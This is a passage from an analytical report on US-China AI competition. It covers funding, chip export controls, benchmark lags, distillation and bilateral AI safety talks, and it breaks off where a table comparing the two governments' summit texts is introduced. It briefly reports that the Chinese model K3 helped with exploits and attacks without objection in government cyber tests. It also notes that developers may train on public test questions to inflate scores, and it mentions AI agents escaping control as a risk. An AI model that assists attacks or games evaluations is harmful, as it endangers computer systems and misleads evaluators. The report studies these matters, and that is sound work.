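The US government has also begun to buy shares in companies, as Chinese guidance funds do. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, slightly more than the total size of China's national AI fund. Most of that money came from grants the previous administration had already awarded to Intel, so the deal's main effect was to give taxpayers shares in return.

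| Source of money | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national AI fund | $8.8 billion | From 2025 | Fund size; only partly invested |
| China's third chip fund | $47 billion | From 2024 | Fund size |
| China's venture guidance fund | $138 billion | 20 years | Target; covers many fields |
| State-backed investors in DeepSeek | About $4.2 billion | October 2026 | Reported investment |
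| US government stake in Intel | $8.9 billion | 2025 | Mostly grants already awarded |
| Alibaba | Over $53 billion | Three years | Planned |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 2026 | Planned early in the year |

By Chan's figures, the last four companies planned to spend nearly five times as much in one year as China's venture guidance fund hopes to raise for two decades. Even Alibaba's much smaller plan averages about $18 billion a year, twice the size of the national AI fund. These sums include cloud services for all kinds of customers, so they overstate spending on frontier models. Still, no plausible correction would make public funding larger than company spending in either country.

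### American chips that Beijing didn't want

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to sell China the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. The requirement stopped sales and led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion. In July the administration reversed its decision. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China.

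By then the Chinese government was the obstacle to H20 sales. Its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that included the April ban to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200's processing score is more than six times that of the H20 and about the same as that of the H100, which Washington had kept out of China since 2022. In January the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for such chips. Nvidia said in February that the US government had approved small amounts, but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them and didn't know whether China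 would let the chips in.

Chinese developers still needed more computing power despite the low sales. They were renting large amounts of it abroad, and a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reports. Sales were probably low because officials wanted to reserve the home market for Chinese chipmakers. If so, they accepted slower progress in AI models for now to make China less dependent on the United States later.

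Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. Nvidia had held at least 90% of the market before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to make 500,000 chips. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects hundreds of them into a single system, which uses more electricity for the same work.

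Manufacturing limits how far this can go. The most advanced chip factories use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns, but export controls bar China from buying the machines. Chinese factories have to print the same patterns in several passes with older machines, and each pass can ruin some of the chips. If each of four passes ruined 10% of the remaining chips, about 66% would survive. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. He expects the controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and perhaps speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

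### Rules for rented chips and for models

A ban on selling chips to China leaves Chinese companies free to rent them elsewhere. The Commerce Department was already concerned about this in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes the warnings the department issued at the same time. It told suppliers to treat a cloud company training models for a Chinese customer as a red flag, since the models might have military uses. It also warned that companies anywhere risked breaking US export law if they used Huawei's Ascend chips.

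Trade talks then held back new restrictions for a while. In September 2025 the department extended its restrictions on listed companies to any business they owned at least half of, which made the restrictions harder to evade through subsidiaries. Six weeks later it suspended this rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025).

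On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department turned its warning about rented chips into a rule, which took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, a Chinese company with computing power above a certain limit. The same applies to companies based in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million, calculated as in the earlier chip rules.

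Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese developer. Each chip has a score of about 15,800, so the total is 7.9 million and the rule doesn't apply. If a second data centre linked to the first rents the same developer another 300, the total rises to 12.6 million, and anyone who knowingly supplies either centre with additional advanced chips needs a licence.

Press reports give different chip counts for the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts it at about 750 H100s or H200s. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for AI since 2026). Both are right, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score more than twice as high as an H100.

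The limit allows small projects but not frontier training. DeepSeek trained V3 in 57 days on 2,048 chips with a combined score of about 32 million. On the largest number of H100s below the limit, the same training would have taken about five months. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres, but this would work much less well for training a single large model than for answering customers' questions.

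Several provisions make the limit harder to evade. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains or provides models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Officials will decide licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

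The department also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies there are exempt if they report regularly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

The new rule formally ended the AI Diffusion rule, including its control on exporting the weights of advanced American models. The US government now restricts the chips that train models more tightly than the models themselves. Developers have also restricted access themselves. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate.

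Such limits can help Chinese competitors. In June 2026 Zhipu was considering a share sale worth billions of dollars. *Zhipu share sale* (Dina, 2026) attributes the opportunity partly to the gap in the market left when Anthropic's model Fable 5 became unavailable. Customers who have downloaded an open-weight model don't risk losing access to it in this way.

The US government has also restricted Chinese models at home, banning DeepSeek from government agencies' computer systems in October 2026. The same week, Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) reported that the company was about to raise twice as much as it had planned.

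### How Beijing responded

The November rule threatened a large part of China's computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast before the rule came out that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). Investors expected Chinese developers to suffer and Chinese chipmakers to gain. The day after the rule came out, shares in the developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by more than 6% at one point, and those of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%.

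China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* in Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. Both ministries said the rule broke an understanding between the two leaders. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials had complained that the minerals were arriving too slowly, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the bargain first.

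The timing also had a domestic explanation. The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, resigned as head of Nvidia. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy around Huang drove the decision. The Commerce Department, which had been criticised as too lenient, said it wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to Politico, the rule was pushed through by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had also called that month for cooperation on testing advanced models.

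### Superintelligence or wide use

American supporters of tighter controls often assume that Beijing is racing to build superintelligence first. If they are wrong, the United States may start the race it fears, as can happen in a trust dilemma.

Chan thinks Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, and he describes separate races in efficiency, adoption and robotics. AI Plus supports his view. ChinaTalk counted 24 mentions of "national security" in the American plan and one in the Chinese plan, where the phrase concerned domestic government. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the strict controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they think American technology companies may be exaggerating the Chinese threat to avoid regulation.

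Public plans are limited evidence, since a government racing in secret might publish the same ones. Rendall and colleagues therefore confine their claim to China's public behaviour, and they cite an NBC News report that people in China are starting to talk about superintelligence. ChinaTalk also warns that the armed forces may have plans for AI even though they are absent from AI Plus.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia's chips is harder to dismiss. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years would probably have taken every H200 it could get. China's leaders seem to have put self-sufficiency ahead of speed, which is consistent with a focus on wide use of AI, but also with a race they expect to last for decades.

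The main evidence on the other side comes from Chinese companies. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described artificial general intelligence as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told DeepSeek's investors in May 2026 that he was pursuing general intelligence. Zhipu's chief executive promised to "relentlessly push the boundaries of AGI capabilities" in *China's AGI Pioneer and Leader Z.ai Listed on Hong Kong Stock Exchange* (2026), a press release from Qiming Venture Partners, a Zhipu investor. Companies have reason to sound ambitious when they are raising money, but The Decoder reports that Liang also said he would put this research ahead of short-term profit, which is not usually how companies attract investors.

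The national AI fund bought voting shares in DeepSeek after Liang had explained his priorities, and other state-backed investors followed with billions of dollars. These investors may simply have wanted cheap Chinese models for the rest of the economy, or a stake in a company whose value was rising fast. But they are now funding frontier research, which makes it harder to separate the government's aims from the companies'.

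China's focus on wide use may be out of necessity. Chan attributes it partly to official priorities and partly to shortages of chips and capital. If shortages are the main reason, Beijing's aims could change as Chinese factories make more chips. Beijing's anger over the November rule doesn't show whether they are, because serving a billion users also takes a great deal of computing power.

On balance, the evidence favours Chan's view of the government's present priorities, but it is a much weaker guide to what Beijing would do if computing power were abundant. If the government concentrated the country's best chips in one project, or stopped developers from publishing their models' weights, that would be a stronger sign of a race than anything in AI Plus. In July 2026 Moonshot was still free to publish the weights of K3, its most capable model.

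## 2026: How far apart the developers are, and why

Moonshot's K3 became the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Arena ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. On a broader index from the company Artificial Analysis, K3 ranked third in the world that month but fell to ninth by mid-September, after American developers had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Estimates of how far Chinese developers trailed in 2026 range from about three to nine months, both because the gap changed during the year and because evaluators measured different things.

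### Results on each yardstick

Most of these estimates give the lag in months between release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such comparisons between the best open-weight models, which in 2026 were mostly Chinese, and the best closed ones.

Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives many models the same tasks and estimates each model's overall ability from the results. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July, the latter in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on hacking for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

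Other figures come from public rankings. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts scores on the Artificial Analysis index into months of lag. *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* (Mint) covers a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison on the LiveBench benchmark, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) gives the Artificial Analysis scores for late November.

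| Month in 2026 | Source | Comparison | Chinese or open-weight models' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months behind |
| May | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January, general ability | 4 months behind |
| June | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months behind |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months behind |
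| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months behind |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months behind |
| September | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months behind |
| October | Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | Score 3% lower |
| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months behind |
| November | Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 47 points against 65 |

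The British results depended on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also ran the models through "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

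K3 did better on the same network a few weeks later. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

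### Why the figures disagree

Percentage gaps are the least informative of these figures. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's scored 83.4, a difference of about 3%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called this the smallest gap on record. But DeepSeek's model missed 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's missed 16.6, so the gap was 14% when measured by points missed. Two months later, in November, the best Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index was 28% below the best American one. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scales, so the change from 3% to 28% doesn't show that the gap grew.

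Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* reported that in March the best American model was rated 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one on Arena. The percentage depends on where the rating scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing any prediction. With ratings around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model in about 56% of direct comparisons.

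A lag in months has a different weakness, because it measures only how long ago a US model reached the Chinese model's current level. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as an OpenAI model 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. If no Chinese model had reached 60 until December, the lag at that level would have been six months. After a jump at the frontier, the lag can therefore look short until later releases show how large the jump was.

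Public tests tend to make trailing developers' models look better than they are. Developers can train a model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, or adjust it to do well on them. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test. The table gives some of CAISI's scores.

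| Test | Access | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | Not public | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench: attacks on a browser component | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since GLM-5.2 also scored little more than half what the American models did on ExploitBench, which is public. Hard tests separate models better than tests on which every model scores over 90. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared separate sets of public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that tests can overstate the gap, because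 testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

Chinese models even did better than American ones in a private test in November. The Israeli security firm A Security built new web applications with hidden flaws, so no model could have trained on them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The test didn't include Anthropic's models, and each model worked inside the firm's own system of four agents. Finding known types of flaw in a web application is a narrower skill than breaking into a network, so Chinese models could still be several months behind in hacking generally.

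In spring 2026, it made little difference whether one compared open models with closed ones or Chinese models with American ones, although the comparisons are different in principle. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, but it scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's general index, below the 151.6 of Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at seven months, and that of open models at four months. The Chinese average is longer partly because it includes years when China was further behind.

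These figures cover only released models. If an American developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it and a Chinese developer releases its model immediately, a measured lag of five months means a real lag of eight. Nobody outside the companies knows how long either side waits.

CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes this and contrasts CAISI's April finding that the gap was widening with the Artificial Analysis index, which showed a steady gap. On short hacking tasks, however, the British institute independently matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did. For general ability, a lag of four to eight months in the first half of 2026 fits both CAISI's results and Epoch AI's. The gap probably widened in the autumn, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in the same weeks,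 which lowered some Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware's figure of nine months is a projection of what the gap might be under tighter controls on chips and distillation.

### Compute, money and use

American developers own far more chips, but Chinese developers have trained nearly as capable models with much less computation. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computation used to train each model.

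| Model | Released | Training operations, in units of 10²⁴ | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 used less than a tenth of GPT-5's computation and scored within two points of it five months later. Epoch AI labels both American estimates speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap. The later models also benefited from methods that researchers had developed in the meantime. Even so, the estimates would have to be very wrong to erase the difference in computation. This difference suggests that a follower can reach a given level with much less computation once others have shown how, and that much of the American computing goes into reaching that level first, running experiments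 and serving customers.

Private investment is even more lopsided. The *AI Index* put it at $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion in China, though these figures omit much of the money from Chinese guidance funds. Zhipu earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sales had passed an annual rate of $65 billion by summer 2026. Even if Zhipu's revenue doubled again in 2026, as it had every year since 2022, Anthropic would earn hundreds of times as much.

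Low prices help explain both China's success with users and its weak revenue. A full run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. So a model can trail by months and still be good enough for paying customers. But Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's AI industry may remain unprofitable until 2030 because more than 1,100 language models compete there on price, which leaves developers dependent on investors to fund the next generation.

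### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials say that Chinese developers caught up partly by copying American models, which they distilled through disguised accounts. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model, selects the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This passes on some of the stronger model's skill without the trial and error that produced it. Developers also routinely distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it used an R1-type model to improve V3.

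The most detailed figures are from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based this on evidence such as internet addresses and request data, but outsiders can't examine its records. According to Chan, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also documented campaigns that spread requests over networks of accounts to hide their origin. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, The Korea Times reports.

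Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Jernite, Chen and colleagues also doubt this in their draft report, *China's AI Policies*, arguing that the American companies' own numbers show minimal access, particularly in DeepSeek's case.

Whether 150,000 exchanges are minimal depends on how a developer uses them. If each is 2,000 tokens long, they total 300 million tokens, or 0.002% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. But answers from a stronger model are most useful in later training, which needs far fewer examples. DeepSeek trained R1 partly on about 800,000 selected examples, and 150,000 would be almost a fifth of that. Later training has also become more important. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that later training would grow from about 5%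 of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

Copying doesn't seem to decide which Chinese developer leads. Anthropic attributed almost four times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot built the stronger model. But Anthropic may have missed other campaigns, and a few well-chosen questions can improve a model more than many careless ones. Chan thinks distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. He points to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine, such as DeepSeek's method for reducing the cost of processing long texts, which Zhipu and others have adopted.

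In general use, K3 came close to the best American models, but it trailed them widely at writing software exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation, or training on another model's answers, as a possible reason. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, and a developer can't copy answers that a model refuses to give. Moonshot may also have put less work into this skill.

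A better test of whether Chinese developers depend on copying began in October 2026, when Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. American developers also increasingly hide their models' reasoning and show only the final answer, which gives a copier less to learn from. The Information, cited by Tom's Hardware, reports that DeepSeek is struggling with this. If copying was essential, Chinese models trained since October should fall behind. The wider gap in November is consistent with that, but Chinese developers were also losing access to rented chips, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had postponed releases for that reason.

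### What explains the present position

American developers are ahead, but Chinese developers are only months behind, with far fewer chips and far less money. The table rates each link proposed to explain these two facts. A link is "shown" if documents or direct tests establish it, "likely" if the evidence favours it over the alternatives, and "unproven" if it is plausible but nobody has isolated its effect.

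| Cause | Proposed link | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip access | Export controls slow Chinese developers | Likely |
| Private capital | High-Flyer's money and chips made DeepSeek's early models possible | Shown |
| Private capital | Much larger spending keeps American developers ahead | Likely |
| Talent | Researchers educated at Chinese universities built leading models | Shown |
| Open research | Chinese developers build on published American and Chinese methods | Shown |
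| State programmes | Public institutes trained some founders and researchers | Shown |
| State programmes | The 2017 plan substantially narrowed the gap in frontier models | Unproven |
| Distillation | Some Chinese developers copied from American models on a large scale | Likely |
| Distillation | Copying accounts for most of the catch-up | Unproven |

Chips and money are hard to separate as causes of the American lead, because a developer needs money to buy chips. But Chinese developers have had trouble getting the best chips even when they could pay for them, and have said so. Chan attributes China's ability to stay close to efficient design, smuggled and rented chips, distillation and other factors, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

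The United States draws part of its lead from people China educated. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. But DeepSeek's largely home-grown team, which was a twentieth the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, shows that a developer doesn't need a large share of the world's best researchers to stay close.

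Open research probably does more than any single company's ingenuity to keep Chinese developers close to American ones. When DeepSeek publishes a way to save computation, its Chinese competitors can use it within months. Jernite and colleagues counted 15 Chinese organisations and four American ones that had published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. In its November 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI noted the growing number of strong Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have each led the Chinese developers since then, so a setback at one company does little harm to China's overall position. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this changing group of leaders with three American champions.

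State money reached DeepSeek and Moonshot too late to explain their rise, and research on earlier subsidies found little sign that officials could pick such companies. The state's best-documented contribution is still education and researchers' experience at public institutes, though it is hard to isolate how much of that the 2017 plan added. Cheap electricity is another advantage often credited to the state. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that advanced chips and memory, not power, limit how much computing Chinese developers can do.

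### What a few months leave for safety work

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders of computer systems to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable open model. Open models offer little protection against misuse. When the two institutes tested K3, it helped with exploits and attacks without objection, The Decoder reports.

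Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, they would have matched these two between August and November. They apparently had not done so by mid-October, since Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Weaker models are already dangerous enough for the delay to matter. In another Epoch AI test, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

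The size of their lead limits how much American developers can slow down without losing first place. Amodei argued in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Suppose the lead is six months, a new generation of models takes six months, and American developers add one month of safety work to each. If Chinese developers keep to their own schedule, the lead shrinks by a month per generation and disappears after three and a half years. If the lead is three months, it disappears in half that time.

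If Chinese developers learn from American models and papers, releasing these later slows Chinese progress too. If Chinese progress depended entirely on American releases, the American lead wouldn't shrink at all. People who believe that copying explains most of China's progress therefore have less reason to fear that China will take the lead if American developers are cautious. The risk is greater if Chinese developers can advance on their own, as Chan's evidence suggests they partly can.

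K3's launch had the opposite effect on policy debate. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took recent Chinese progress as proof that the United States could not risk slowing development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody gave a clear answer, and the policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Unless officials say in advance how large a lead is enough, learning that the lead is nine months rather than three would not commit anyone to spending the extra six months on safety.

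## 2023–2026: What the two governments have agreed on AI risk

The United States and China first signed the same text on the dangers of frontier AI in November 2023. Over the next three years, their leaders agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and their officials began a dialogue on AI and promised to warn each other of serious incidents. None of these agreements limits what either country's developers may build or gives either government a way to check what the other is doing. Only the statement on nuclear weapons amounts to shared rules for separate systems, which is the shallowest level of joint control.

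### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and mentions cyberattacks, biotechnology and problems of human control. The signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop policies to deal with them, but each could choose its own policies, so it is hard to say what would break the promise.

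On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, joined several developers in supporting plans for governments to test models before release. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement but the United States refused to.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. In *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, 李, a Chinese specialist in technology and security, traces the 2026 dialogue back to this meeting. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led the Chinese side. The two delegations issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans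 raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments announced no second round while Biden was president.

The two governments found it easier to agree at the United Nations, where less was at stake. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions without a vote: an American one in March on safe AI and a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries develop AI.

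The most specific commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to both governments, the two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

The Lima statement was a small concession for both governments, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Under the statement, an AI system could still analyse radar data, report an incoming attack and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide would formally be in control but might be unable to judge whether the system was right. Neither government can check whether the other is complying, because each keeps the workings of its nuclear command secret.

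### China's plan for a world organisation

In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, China's premier, Li Qiang, presented an action plan for the global governance of AI at a conference in Shanghai. He also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which might have its headquarters in the city. The plan, which China wrote alone and which isn't binding, calls for risk testing, the sharing of information about threats and a larger role for the United Nations. Two months later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI governance.

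Asia Times (2026) reports that China then formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. By September, China had also founded an international organisation for AI cooperation, according to a foreign reporter's question quoted in 經濟通's *中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通*.

A reporter contrasted China's broad programme of ethical rules, procedures and human control with the narrower American interest in AI safety and warnings between particular parties, and suggested that the new US–China arrangement looked more like the American idea. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, didn't answer directly. He said China still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to talk to Washington. China can pursue both, but a warning system between two governments gives other countries no part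 in decisions that may affect them.

### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to South China Morning Post (2026), Guo said afterwards that the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue. The specialists DigiChina consulted for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

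The two governments also disagreed about what the summit as a whole had achieved. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts and found that Washington was promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) based this stability on "fairness and reciprocity". By September, both governments had added "respect", a word Beijing has long used for its preferred relationship with Washington.

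The first AI session took place in the United States in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, chaired the session, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva talks. Bessent and He are much more senior and meet often, so they have a better chance of turning an idea into an agreement. But either government could use safety talks as leverage in a tariff dispute, or suspend the safety and trade talks together. The dialogue faced its first such test in November, when Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Beijing threatened to retaliate but went ahead with the meeting.

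After the September session, Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue that would include an emergency line. He hoped to begin work on protocols for the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state groups that use AI for cyberattacks.

### Two texts from one summit

Xi then visited Washington on 23–25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese list appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The table compares the two lists' passages on AI.

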